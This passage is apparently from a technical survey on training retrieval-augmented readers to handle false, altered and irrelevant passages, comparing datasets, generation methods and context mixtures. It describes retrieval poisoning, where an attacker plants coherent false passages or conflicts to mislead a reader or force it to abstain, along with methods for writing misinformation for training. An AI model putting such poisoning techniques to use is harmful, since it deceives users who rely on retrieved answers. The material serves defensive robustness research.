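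On altered passages, the reader's passage answer matched the substituted one 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a reader trained only on true passages. A reader trained on the same examples to give only the passage answer reached 85.0%, so the second answer didn't cause this improvement. But the second answer could help warn that a passage is false, because the two answers differed on 81.5% of altered passages and only 6.5% of true ones. Without the unanswerable examples in training, the answers differed on under 8% of altered passages.

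The reader's memory can't explain why it appears so good at detecting false passages in these figures. With no passage, its memory answer was correct only 31.1% of the time. With a true passage, its memory answer and passage answer disagreed only 6.5% of the time, far less often than they would have if it had used the same memory. It must usually have copied the passage answer as its memory answer, and done so much less often when the passage was altered. Something about the altered text probably caused this difference. Neeman and colleagues themselves suggest that the reader may have responded to the text being somewhat unnatural.

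The altered passages may have helped the reader find the original answer. Its answers from memory were correct 44.7% of the time with an altered passage, compared with 31.1% with no passage. For example, the passage about Brazil still lists the neighbors of Ukraine, which is a strong hint. When the correct answer had never occurred in the training data, accuracy with altered passages was only 12.7%. So the warning might well fail on a coherent false passage, or on a fact that was not in this training data.

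Disclosing conflicts is still an attractive goal, but recent models do it unreliably. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, false documents about psychology, economics and health. They used only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. In multiple-choice tests on these and two older datasets, the models usually adopted the document's answer on every dataset except one, whose claims were more obviously false. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

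When Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. In the multiple-choice tests, Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. Training could presumably fix this omission more easily than a failure to detect the conflict. Exact match can't adequately grade answers that report a conflict, because a good response mentions both answers and identifies the source of each, so Luo and colleagues used a language model as the judge.

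Abstention is a simpler target, but it has proved hard for readers to learn. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, wanted readers to avoid giving a single answer when their passages supported several. Conflicts lowered the readers' confidence only slightly, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of them. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model, a calibrator, to decide when the reader should abstain, which helped moderately.

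Longpre and colleagues object that abstention "simply exchanges incorrect answers for no answers". An attacker could exploit even a reader that abstained perfectly. If any conflict makes the reader abstain, one planted passage is enough to stop it from answering a question it would otherwise get right.

### When each target is right

The reader should learn to give the substituted answer when the passages are more reliable than its memory. Shaier and colleagues argue that a relevant passage should always take priority because the world keeps changing, and they mention new treatments in medicine. A hospital whose system searches only its own reviewed guidelines would want the model to give a revised dose immediately, however strongly its training favored the old one.

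Following the passage is also right when the question is about the document itself. Someone who asks what figure a contract specifies wants the figure in the contract, even if it is a mistake. *FIDES* (2026), a method for making models follow documents without further training, is explicitly meant to keep answers faithful to the document, not to make them factually correct when the retriever returns something wrong. On models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it raised agreement with conflicting documents by 14 to 28 percentage points over standard RAG, so in some settings readers still follow their passages less than their users might want.

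Still, the original reason for this training has weakened. Longpre and colleagues were responding to T5 readers trained on one passage per question. A year later, Chen and colleagues found a memorization ratio of only 3.6% in a T5-based reader trained on 100 unaltered passages per question. Kortukov and colleagues conclude from their results that models ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. The models that Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly adopted false answers to questions they could answer correctly. If a reader like these searches the open web, training it further to follow its passages looks like the wrong priority.

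The original answer is the better target when strangers can add to the collection and the questions concern stable facts that the reader can answer reliably from memory. The case for it is weaker if either condition fails. For recent events, relying on memory would do more harm than good unless most passages were false. Even for stable facts, the training set should include true passages that correct the reader's mistakes, or training will reward the reader for rejecting any passage that contradicts its memory.

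Giving both answers makes most sense when a person will read the response and can check it. It's less useful in an automated system that must act on one answer. Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would do much more harm than a missing one and an attacker would gain little by making the reader abstain.

Many systems will face more than one of these situations. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's word choices, with a truth mode for questions about the world and a strict mode for questions about the context. Removing the component that indicates which mode applies lowered accuracy in both modes. The paper concludes that conflicts between context and memory "cannot be resolved with a fixed source preference".

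The same idea could work in training. A trainer could use the passage about Brazil twice, with the target Brazil when the instruction is to answer according to the passage, and the target Ukraine when the instruction is to give the true answer. The two examples would no longer teach opposite lessons, because the instruction would specify which kind of answer the user wanted. When the user wanted the true answer, though, the reader would still have to distinguish a false passage from a correction.

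## How do language models write false passages for training?

A language model can rewrite a true passage to support another answer, write a new passage around a chosen wrong answer, or change one claim and leave the rest nearly unchanged. These methods can produce falsehoods that entity substitution can't, such as an invented study or a misleading omission. They can also correct details that no longer fit after a name is swapped. But unlike with entity substitution, the trainer doesn't know exactly what has changed, so someone has to check the result.

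Researchers built most of the collections described below to test readers, not to train them. The same passages can be used for training once they have target answers. Flaws matter more in training, though, because a mislabeled passage rewards the reader for a mistake instead of slightly distorting a test score.

### Rewriting a true passage

Hong and colleagues built their dataset MacNoise by rewriting. They gave the model a question, a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and the list of accepted answers. They told it to act as a novelist and rewrite the passage so that it gave a different answer, under three rules:

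- The passage must still answer the question, and the names and phrases in the question must stay as they are.
- The passage must be about as long as the original.
- The original answer must not appear. If the model can't remove it, the passage must negate it or stop supporting it.

The model chose the wrong answer itself. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the test passages, so the system was tested on passages from a stronger model than the one that wrote its training passages.

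The correct answer to one question, about the southernmost part of Canada, is Middle Island in Lake Erie. Entity substitution replaced the island's name with Mid Glamorgan, a former Welsh county. GPT-4 replaced it with South Point Island, a plausible name for an island there. In the passage about Victoria's Secret, GPT-4 changed the founder's name to John Thompson and his wife's surname to Thompson.

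Hong and colleagues sorted the 146 altered passages in a sample of GPT-4's work by hand:

| Type of change | Share | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Local revision | 45.2% | Replaced the answer and made minor edits around it |
| Entity replacement that fits its context | 24.0% | Replaced the answer with something that suits the passage |
| Global revision | 21.9% | Rewrote most of the passage |
| Added context | 8.9% | Replaced the answer and added sentences to justify the new one |

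78% of the passages are essentially entity substitutions with the surrounding text tidied up, which is less variety than the method allows. Hong and colleagues also rewrote only passages that entity substitution could have altered, so "why" questions still never come with a false passage, although a language model could easily have written one.

Every passage in the sample still answered its question. The share with a valid answer was 91.8%, compared with 100% for entity substitution, so about one passage in twelve seems to have lacked one. The passages were also longer despite the length rule, averaging 123 compared with 106 for entity substitution.

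The prompt also told the model to write in a "completely different style" from the original, which matters more for training because the true passages in the same context keep their Wikipedia wording. If the model followed this instruction, a reader could tell true from false by style alone, the shortcut that misled the classifiers of Wan and colleagues. Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on MacNoise to flag altered passages, and that classifier could have used the same shortcut.

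### Writing a new passage around a wrong answer

A model that starts from a wrong answer doesn't need a true passage to write a false one. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two sources of false text. Someone may use a model to write disinformation on purpose, or a model may hallucinate and write something false by mistake. In simulations of both, machine-written misinformation cut the performance of question-answering systems by up to 87%.

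ConflictQA, a dataset by Xie and colleagues, contains both kinds. After a model had written background to its own answer, as with the Ransohoff passage, they had ChatGPT write a second passage supporting a different answer.

When ChatGPT gets the facts wrong, as with *The Cardinal*, the false passage is its own background passage, which is a hallucination. When it gets them right, the false passage is the one written to specification. A language model writes both passages, so a reader can't identify the false one by detecting machine-written text. But hallucinated passages are available only for questions the model gets wrong, so a more accurate model produces fewer of them.

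A trainer can specify much of a false passage in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did for a collection built to test research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they drew up a plan with one false conclusion and 15 institutions, five each of high, medium and low authority. For each institution, the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro then wrote a scientific paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post supporting that conclusion. This produced 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all, of which 5,933 passed the checks.

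The style of a false document affects how often agents adopt its conclusion. Across six open-source configurations, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like papers and in 37.5% when they looked like posts. Lowering the institution's authority from high to low reduced the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Training a reader only on false encyclopedia entries would not expose it to these differences.

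Zhu and colleagues compared four models by hand before choosing one to write the passages, and they noted habits that appeared in the text. GLM-5 credited a document to a "Dr. Elena Rostova" without being asked for an author. Qwen3.5 gave institutions English names in a Chinese-language task, and Kimi 2.6 began a document in English and switched to Chinese partway through. If only the false passages in a training set have such oddities, they are artifacts, and the reader might, for example, simply learn to distrust papers from unfamiliar institutes. The collection contains no true documents in matching styles, so a trainer using it would have to write those too.

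### Changing one claim

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, edited true passages as lightly as they could. MIRAGE itself is a defense that compares the claims in different passages before the reader answers, and the edited passages served to test it. For each question they collected web search results, then gave GPT-4o-mini the question, one passage and one of four types of error:

- **Unambiguous** edits change one fact that a person could check, such as a year, a count or a place, and leave the rest largely unchanged.
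- **Conflicting** edits paraphrase the passage and reverse a claim, for example from "was not convicted" to "was convicted".
- **Misleading** edits keep some true statements but omit a condition or emphasize a rare exception, so that a person would draw the wrong conclusion.
- **Fabricated** edits add plausible details that don't exist, such as a committee or a study.

The model had to stay on topic, write in a neutral encyclopedic tone, and avoid web addresses, vague comparisons and any hint that the text was false. It returned the passage with a sentence or two explaining what was wrong with it. MIRAGE never received these explanations, but a trainer could use them to teach a reader to recognize such errors.

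Eletter and colleagues aimed to preserve 50% to 80% of the words, so these "minimal" edits could change as much as half a passage. Only the unambiguous type comes close to a one-word swap. Misleading passages should deceive through framing alone, but the general instructions also required the model to change at least one concrete fact. Some of these passages may therefore contain an ordinary factual error instead of a deceptive selection of truths, which is the kind of text that is otherwise hardest to find for training a reader.

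The model also doesn't receive a wrong answer to aim for. This suits the test questions, which ask for long answers such as a biography, because any wrong fact makes such an answer worse. For a question with a short answer, an edit could change a date that the question doesn't ask about, leaving a gold passage that contains a mistake but still supports the correct answer.

The edits mislead readers. With clean passages, GPT-4o-mini scored 85.3 on a measure of factual accuracy, averaged over four datasets. With only edited passages it scored 39.9, well below the 75.9 it reached with no passages.

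If a model alters 20 passages one at a time, they will also tend to be wrong in different ways and contradict one another, which can reveal that the set was edited. MIRAGE relies heavily on such contradictions. It rejected every set in which all the passages had been edited and accepted 87.2% of the clean sets. Eletter and colleagues concede that misinformation repeated across sources could look trustworthy to their system. Zhu and colleagues' documents avoid these contradictions because all the documents for one task support the same conclusion.

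### Checking the result

Like a swapped passage, a written passage must support an answer *a′* that is actually wrong, and it must not also support the correct answer *a*.

Researchers usually test whether a passage supports an answer with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Xie and colleagues used one to discard passages that didn't support their intended answer. When Eletter and colleagues used an entailment model to compare claims, its labels matched those of human annotators on 90.7% of 150 pairs, but it identified only 71.4% of the pairs that the annotators considered unsupported. A filter with the same error rate would let through more than a quarter of the unsupported passages.

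The trainer can run the same tool again with *a* in place of *a′* to check whether the passage also supports the correct answer. Searching the passage for the correct answer is simpler but unreliable, because it misses paraphrases and rejects passages that mention the answer only to deny it. Remaining support for the correct answer may also be hard to notice. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added machine-written false documents to questions that require several steps of reasoning. On one dataset, a version of their system improved slightly as the number of false documents rose. They suspect that the documents still contained correct details that the system could use.

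Neither test shows that *a′* is wrong, since an answer can differ from the reference answer without being wrong. In one example from MacNoise, the question is when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and the reference answer is 1995. GPT-4 wrote a passage in which the Bills won it in 2020, for the first time since 1995, with 13 wins and 3 losses, all of which is true. They won the division again in the following years, so 2020 isn't the right answer either, but it is closer than 1995. A reader trained on this example would be rewarded for rejecting a mostly accurate passage in favor of an outdated answer.

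The passage, one of the examples that Hong and colleagues chose to print, has two other flaws. It still contains the original answer, in the phrase about the first title since 1995, and it still has the title "1995 Buffalo Bills season".

Zhu and colleagues checked falsehood most thoroughly, comparing every false conclusion with authoritative sources by hand. Five models also checked each document. If any of them judged its central claim to be real, the writer revised the document and the models judged it again. People then removed poor-quality documents. This procedure favors falsehoods that a search can expose. This suits agents that can search, but a reader with only its memory and a few passages may have no way to tell that the claims are false.

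### When a judge selects for plausibility

It takes less work to ask a model for misinformation and keep whatever another model rates as convincing. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this and then checked the narratives they had collected. Four language models wrote 10,794 short narratives about recent events in politics, health, finance, education and public services. The standard prompt asked directly for a confident false narrative. GPT-4o-mini then estimated how credible each narrative would seem to an average person and whether people would share it. It accepted 8,201, or 76%.

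Two annotators examined 150 of the accepted narratives:

| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| True | 114 |
| Unverifiable | 28 |
| Misleading | 8 |
| Verifiably false | 0 |

With a sample of this size, the true share of verifiably false narratives could be as high as 2.5%. Agreement between the annotators on the four categories was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.151, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But on the 60 narratives that both examined, they disagreed only about whether something was true or unverifiable, never about whether it was a problem. Their disagreement therefore makes the split between 114 and 28 uncertain, but doesn't cast doubt on the finding that almost none of the narratives were false.

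The shortage of false narratives came mainly from the models that wrote them, not from the judge. The judge rejected only 24% of the narratives, so even if all of those had been false, about three quarters of what the models wrote would not have been. A model that has to sound credible about a real event can easily write something true. One narrative, for example, describes transit agencies adding buses on election day on routes that serve polling places.

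Selecting for plausibility does not correct this, because the easiest way for a passage to seem plausible is to be accurate. It can also remove the falsehoods that a trainer most wants. For the same topics and events, the judge accepted 90% of narratives written as news reports but only 45% of those that told people to do something. When Kanaan and colleagues asked for notices with concrete instructions, it accepted none of 400 about consumer finance and one of 400 about disaster relief. Its choices also did not closely match human opinion. People rated the accepted narratives an average of 3.24 on a five-point scale of trustworthiness and the rejected ones 2.95.

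If a trainer had labeled the 150 narratives false and rewarded a reader for rejecting them, at least 114 of the labels would have been wrong. The reader would have learned to reject ordinary announcements, and a high rejection rate on held-out narratives from the same source would have looked like success. A plausibility filter is useful for removing absurd passages, but only after another check has shown that the passages are false.

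The clearest problems in the sample were the eight misleading narratives, which all repeated a single made-up statistic that the researchers had put in the prompt. This suggests it is better to choose the false claim first and then ask for text that supports it.

Kanaan and colleagues did much the same for their later experiments, which include training models to refuse false requests. They wrote notices from fictional organizations and paired each with a genuine notice from the same organization. Two of the researchers checked 50 pairs and agreed after discussion that 48 of the notices contained a false claim.

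### How the methods compare with entity substitution

| Method | Cost | Control | Variety | Likely artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution | Very low, with no language model | Known wrong answer, rest of the text unchanged | Names, dates and numbers | Mismatched context, unlikely names |
| Rewriting | One request per passage, plus checks | The writer picks the answer and may change anything | Wide in principle, mostly replaced answers in MacNoise | Style, length, leftover titles |
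| New passage | One request per passage, plus extensive checks | The trainer picks the answer, style and source | Widest | The writer's habits |
| Small edit | One request per passage, plus checks | Much of the text stays, but the edit may miss the question | Wrong facts, reversals, framing and inventions | Contradictions between edited passages |

The cost of generating passages used to be a serious obstacle. In 2023, GPT-4 output cost 30 times as much per word as GPT-3.5-turbo output, and Hong and colleagues limited their GPT-4 passages to 256 questions from each of two datasets. Generating passages is much cheaper today, so checking them is probably the larger expense. Zhu and colleagues needed five verdicts on each of 6,000 documents, which meant 30,000 searches and judgments before any revisions. By comparison, Ju and colleagues swapped entities in a whole dataset within hours.

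Writing false passages with a language model also gives less control than entity substitution. A global revision changes almost everything in the passage, not just the answer. And because MacNoise let the model choose the wrong answer, a program has to extract that answer from the passage before it can count how often a reader repeats it. The procedure is also harder to repeat. OpenAI's models changed while Hong and colleagues were building MacNoise, and the team had to add examples to the prompt to keep the quality consistent.

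Language-model methods are better when the trainer wants coherent passages or falsehoods other than swapped names. It is less clear whether they leave fewer artifacts. They remove the mismatches that a person would notice, but they can introduce differences in style throughout the passage. If language models write all the false passages and people write all the true ones, the reader can learn to detect machine writing instead of falsehood. It would then reject an accurate summary written by a model and accept a false passage written by a person.

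Even when the same model writes both the true and false passages, the two may still differ in style. Kanaan and colleagues found that asking for misinformation changed how models wrote. They compared neutral text with misinformation from the same two models on the same topics. The misinformation contained vague phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months" between 0.90 and 1.68 times per paragraph on average, while the neutral text contained none.

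A better remedy would be to use one instruction for both kinds of passage, such as "write an encyclopedia entry in which the answer to this question is X", where X is the true answer half the time. The model might still recognize the wrong answers and write about them differently, so the trainer should test for remaining differences, for example by training a small classifier on the passages without the questions. If the classifier can tell true passages from false ones when the people and places are invented, so that knowledge of the world can't help, the passages still contain artifacts.

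## How are true, irrelevant and false passages combined in one training context?

The other passages in a context affect what a reader can learn from a false one. Building a training set requires at least six choices about its contexts, and either extreme can be a mistake for each choice.

| Choice | At one extreme | At the other |
|---|---|---|
| Number of passages | One: the reader never practices comparing passages | Very many: training costs more, and a single false passage rarely affects the answer |
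| Share of false passages | None: it learns to trust every passage | All: it learns to ignore passages |
| Presence of a gold passage | Always: it learns that some passage must have the answer | Never: it learns to answer from memory, or to guess |
| Hardness of irrelevant passages | Unrelated: it learns only to notice a change of subject | Almost an answer: some may really be answers, so it learns to reject good passages |
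| Order | Gold always first: it learns the position | Random: it can't learn to use the retriever's ranking |
| Share of clean contexts (those with no false passage) | None: it learns that something is always wrong | All: it never practices rejecting a falsehood |

If the false passages in a context all support the same wrong answer, the reader can learn to answer by counting passages. When gold passages outnumber false ones in every training example, it can get a perfect score by picking the most common answer, but it will fail once an attacker plants enough copies. When every example has one gold passage and several false ones, it can get a perfect score by picking the least common answer, which would work badly on ordinary search results. Counting stops helping only if the majority is wrong about as often as it is right, but then the reader also learns to ignore agreement between sources,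 which is often real evidence.

### Training with irrelevant passages

Early training recipes included no deliberately false passages and aimed only to keep irrelevant ones from harming the model's answers. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such harm. Llama-2-13B correctly named Steve Burton as the actor who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital*, but it answered wrongly when a search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper.

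Yoran and colleagues trained the reader on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, with one passage each. The passage was equally likely to be the top Google result, a result from around ninth place, or the top result for a different question. The target was always the correct answer. With an irrelevant passage, the reader can produce that answer only from memory, so they dropped questions that a much larger model, code-davinci-002, couldn't answer without passages. This is sensible, although the smaller reader won't know everything the larger model does.

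A comparison with a reader trained only on top results isolates the effect of the mixture. Averaged over three datasets, the mixture raised scores by only 0.2 points when the test passage was the top result and 0.4 points when it was a low-ranked one. The gain was 3.2 points when the passage came from a different question, which is the easiest kind of bad passage to recognize.

Low-ranked passages may be a more important problem than random ones, because they more often contain a wrong answer that the reader can copy. When Yoran and colleagues examined errors the model made on Natural Questions before training, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time with low-ranked passages and 37% of the time with random ones.

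*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) used larger contexts. Each example has a question and several irrelevant passages, usually four. A share *P* of examples also include the gold passage, and the rest leave it out. The target answer quotes the text it relies on. One question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target answer quotes a passage linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi, and does not use a passage about a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta.

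The best value of *P* was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. Adding irrelevant passages usually worked better than training with the gold passage alone, and the best number to add ranged from one on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps, to three on Natural Questions. These results support including irrelevant passages, but they don't give a ratio that can be reused on other datasets.

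Leaving out the gold passage forces the reader to memorize the answer. Zhang, Patil and colleagues intended this, because they tested the reader on the same collection of documents it was trained on. Memorizing makes sense for a company whose system always searches the same manuals. A reader for the open web would mostly memorize answers it will never need again, and might learn to make up others. The recipe also keeps the same target when the gold passage is missing so, taken literally, it rewards the reader for quoting a passage that isn't in its context.

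### A complete training example

Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, also included false passages. They took the top five search results for each question and replaced each result with a defective passage with probability τ. An irrelevant replacement was either a passage on the same subject without the answer, taken from below rank 50 in the search results, or a random passage from the whole collection.

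The third kind of replacement was a false passage. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, then rewrote the original passages to support it. The false passages for a question therefore agree with one another, as an attacker's passages would.

The paper's example question is which album features the Pink Floyd song "Time". The passages below are made up to fit the roles in that example.

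| Passage | Role | Target judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Time" is the fourth track on *The Dark Side of the Moon*, which Pink Floyd released in March 1973. | Gold | Helps answer the question |
| Pink Floyd formed in London in 1965 and became famous for elaborate concerts. | Irrelevant, same subject | Possibly relevant, but doesn't help |
| Nirvana formed in Aberdeen, Washington, in 1987. | Irrelevant, different subject | Irrelevant |
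| "Time" is the fourth track on *Wish You Were Here*, which Pink Floyd released in March 1973. | False | Contains incorrect information |

Tu and colleagues train the reader on two tasks with contexts like this one. In defect detection, the reader judges every passage, and the target is the last column of the table. In utility extraction, the reader answers the question, and the target is *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

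The reader can learn the target because the first and last passages conflict and it has two ways to decide between them. It may have memorized which album the song is on, since the album is one of the best-selling of all time. Or it may have memorized that *Wish You Were Here* came out in 1975, which doesn't fit the date in the false passage. Either way, training rewards the reader for comparing the passages and checking them against facts it has memorized.

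Small changes to the context would change what the reader learns. Without the gold passage, the reader could still answer from memory, but it would no longer be trained to compare passages. If the song were by an obscure band, the reader couldn't use memory to resolve the conflict between passages, and its only remaining cue might be that a small language model had written one of them. With three more passages naming *Wish You Were Here*, the reader would be trained to go against a majority.

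The labels are less reliable in practice than in this example. Tu and colleagues treat every search result they didn't replace as helpful, although many top-five results don't contain the answer. Rewriting can also leave a passage true if the original never mentioned the correct answer.

One of their case studies seems to show this. The question asks for the home city of the group that took over Roden Brothers, a Canadian tableware maker, in 1953, and the answer is Montreal. Both passages labeled false say that Roden Brothers began in Toronto and that Henry Birks and Sons later took it over. Both statements appear to be true, but neither passage says where Birks had its headquarters. A reader trained on such labels learns to label true but unhelpful passages as incorrect.

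### What happens as the share of false passages rises

Tu and colleagues trained two small readers, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on examples from three question-answering datasets. They then tested them on 3,000 new questions with different shares of defective passages. These are the exact-match scores when all the defective passages were false:

| Probability of replacing each passage | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
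|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original search results) | 43.8% | 48.4% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| 0.4 | 32.8% | 44.2% | 30.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 (all five false) | 9.0% | 33.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |

With no passages, untrained Llama scored 26.5% and untrained Qwen 20.8%. Given five false passages, the untrained readers scored much lower than this, while the trained readers still scored higher.

The trained readers did surprisingly well with no true passage to rely on. Some of the improvement may come from learning to give short answers in the expected form, which raises exact match scores. Tu and colleagues don't report how the trained readers perform without any passages, so this effect is hard to isolate.

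The false passages also seem to have helped. Trained Llama scored 33.8% with five false passages and 28.2% with five random ones. Similarly, Neeman and colleagues found that altered passages helped their reader recall the original answer. A false passage about the song "Time" still mentions Pink Floyd and 1973, which may be enough for the model to recall the right album.

The same small model wrote the false passages for training and testing, and most of the true passages were unaltered Wikipedia text, so the readers could have learned to recognize that model's writing. Their scores show that they can handle this kind of falsehood, but provide little evidence of how they would handle a false passage written by a person.

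The five values of τ used in training ranged from 0.2 to 1. In a context of five passages, the chance that none is replaced is (1 − τ)⁵, which is 33% when τ is 0.2, 8% when it is 0.4 and 0 when it is 1. If the five values were equally common, only about 8% of the training contexts had no replacements. Accuracy on the original search results still rose, so a training set may not need many such contexts, at least if most of the others contain some true passages.

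The contexts with τ = 1 are harder to justify. Llama could answer only about a quarter of the test questions from memory. If the training questions were similar, then for most of them the reader could learn only the answer from a context with no true passage.

### One true passage and one false passage

Each of the 1,653 training examples in *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) pairs one extract from a real document, such as a legal text or a scientific paper, with one fictitious counterpart written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the target answer, using only the real extract.

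After 20 training steps, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 77.0% to 98.2%. The test set had about 165 examples, so the reader made about 3 errors instead of 38. GPT-4o judged the answers, counting an answer as accurate if every detail in it appeared in the true extract. A partial answer could therefore count as accurate, but ratings for helpfulness and depth also rose, so the reader didn't improve just by saying less.

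It is less clear how the reader identified the true extract. It was instructed to use only the information provided, not its own knowledge, and it couldn't rely on counting because there was always one extract on each side. The remaining cues were the text and the file names, both of which differed between the true and fictitious versions. A reader that learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing would do very well on this test, because GPT-4o also wrote the fictitious extracts in the test set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their passages may contain artifacts of this kind.

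Because the fixed pairing puts exactly one false extract in every example, the reader never sees two true passages that complement each other. It could learn to pick the better passage and discard the other, even when a good answer needs both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one pairing may not generalize, and their dataset includes two more relevant extracts per example for building larger contexts. They didn't test the reader on contexts without a false passage, so it's unclear how much this matters.

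### Choosing harder passages

Irrelevant passages differ widely in how likely they are to mislead a reader. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure this by giving a model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, and telling it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. They define the passage's distracting effect as

DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*),

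where P is the probability that the model gives this reply. A score near 0 means that the model recognizes the passage as useless. A score near 1 means that it is likely to answer anyway. They first remove any passage that contains or implies the correct answer. A model might also answer from memory, which would raise the score, so they use it only to compare passages for the same question.

The measure predicts real errors. When Amiraz and colleagues placed a passage scoring above 0.8 alongside the gold passage, the accuracy of seven models fell by about 6 to 11 points. Passages scoring below 0.2 lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points.

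A passage can score high without containing a false statement. In one case, the question was when a car first had an airbag, and the correct answer was the 1970s. According to one passage, the Porsche 944 Turbo became the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard in 1987. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1987, even though it also had the gold passage. A false passage would presumably also score high, since it offers an answer. Training on high-scoring passages therefore mixes two skills, reading the question carefully and doubting what a passage claims.

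Amiraz and colleagues looked for distracting passages in several ways:

- They used ordinary search, with and without a second model to rerank the results.
- They subtracted the answer's vector from the question's, so that the search would find passages related to the question but not to its answer.
- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that discussed a related topic, described a hypothetical or past situation, mentioned a wrong answer only to deny it, or offered a wrong answer as a guess.

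For Llama-3.1-8B, reranked search found the most distracting passage for 52% of questions, and other methods found it for the rest. Reranking made the top irrelevant results more distracting, so a better retriever can make the reader's task harder.

They then trained readers on 800 questions with five passages each, in random order. Half of the contexts in their "hard" training set had one gold passage and the four most distracting passages they could find, while the other half had five distracting passages and no gold passage. The baselines were the same readers trained on the top five results of an ordinary search, with or without reranking. The largest gain in overall accuracy was for Llama-3.2-3B on the WebQA dataset, from 42.1% after ordinary training to 49.7% after hard training.

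The harder passages may not have caused this gain. Half of the hard contexts had no gold passage, whereas the reported accuracies imply that only about a fifth of the ordinary ones lacked one. Most of the improvement came on questions without a gold passage. On Natural Questions, hard training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these questions from 21.0% to 32.0%, but lowered it from 62.4% to 59.8% on questions with one. Easier passages might have worked just as well if the gold passage had been missing equally often.

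*PRISMRAG* (Kachuee, Gollapudi et al., 2025) puts the gold passage and a distracting, altered copy of it in the same training context. To create the copy, a language model first makes the question vaguer, for example by leaving out a date. It then changes names, places or dates in the passage so that it answers the vague question but not the original question. A critic scores the copy for relevance, for how distracting it is, and for how closely its length and layout match the gold passage. The process repeats until the copy scores at least 4 out of 5 or has been through five rounds.

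In this design, the original question contains the detail that separates the two passages, so the reader can tell them apart without relying on memory. This trains the reader not to answer a question about this year's final from a passage about last year's. That should help with many misleading search results, but it wouldn't help with the Ransohoff passage, which is wrong even though it matches its question perfectly.

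The method raised the average factuality score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct over 12 benchmarks from 78.4% without training to 83.8%. The score is the share of accurate answers minus the share with false or misleading content. Kachuee and colleagues' re-creation of the RAFT recipe averaged 80.9%. Their own method lowered the score from 83% to 71% on FinQA, a test of financial calculations, and from 93% to 89% on HotpotQA, though each of these tests had only 100 questions.

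Only a quarter of the training examples contained a distracting passage. The rest taught the reader to plan its reasoning before answering. On 643 questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies web pages with its questions, the full method scored 39.2%, compared with 37.0% without the distracting examples and 34.2% for the untrained model. The distracting passages probably helped, but the evidence is weak because the 2.2-point difference is only about 14 questions.

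### What changing the mixture does

Most of these papers compare their whole method with an untrained reader, so their results don't isolate the effect of the mixture. Three comparisons come closer to isolating it because both readers were trained and differed mainly in their training contexts. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Comparison | Good or ordinary contexts | Bad contexts |
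|---|---|---|
| Yoran and colleagues: mixed passages instead of top results only, average of three datasets | +0.2 | +3.2 (random passage) |
| Tu and colleagues, Llama: answering from defective contexts instead of original ones | −1.3 | +11.1 (all five false) |
| Tu and colleagues, Qwen: the same | −0.1 | +8.7 (all five false) |
| Amiraz and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions: hard contexts instead of search results | −3.1 | +8.5 (hard contexts) |

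The comparison by Tu and colleagues is the most informative for false passages. Both readers learned to detect defects, but only one practiced answering from defective contexts. That practice reduced performance little or not at all on the original search results and improved it a great deal when every passage was false.

The detection task also seems to matter. On the original search results, Llama scored 43.8% before training, 42.7% after it practiced answering from defective contexts without learning to detect defects, and 48.4% after training with the full method.

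Amiraz and colleagues found a larger drop. On ordinary search results, their 8-billion-parameter reader trained on hard contexts scored 0.4 to 3.1 points lower on all four datasets than the one trained on search results. Their overall averages don't show this because a third of the test contexts were hard ones built in the same way as the training contexts.

Training on false passages raises the reader's average score only if bad contexts are common enough. If it lowers the score by *c* points on good contexts and raises it by *g* points on bad ones, the share of bad contexts must exceed *c* / (*c* + *g*). For Llama in the experiment by Tu and colleagues, this threshold is about 10% if every passage in a bad context is false. If only 40% of the passages are false, the gain shrinks to 2.9 points and the threshold rises to about 31%. Bad contexts might never be that common in a system that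 searches a well-maintained collection.

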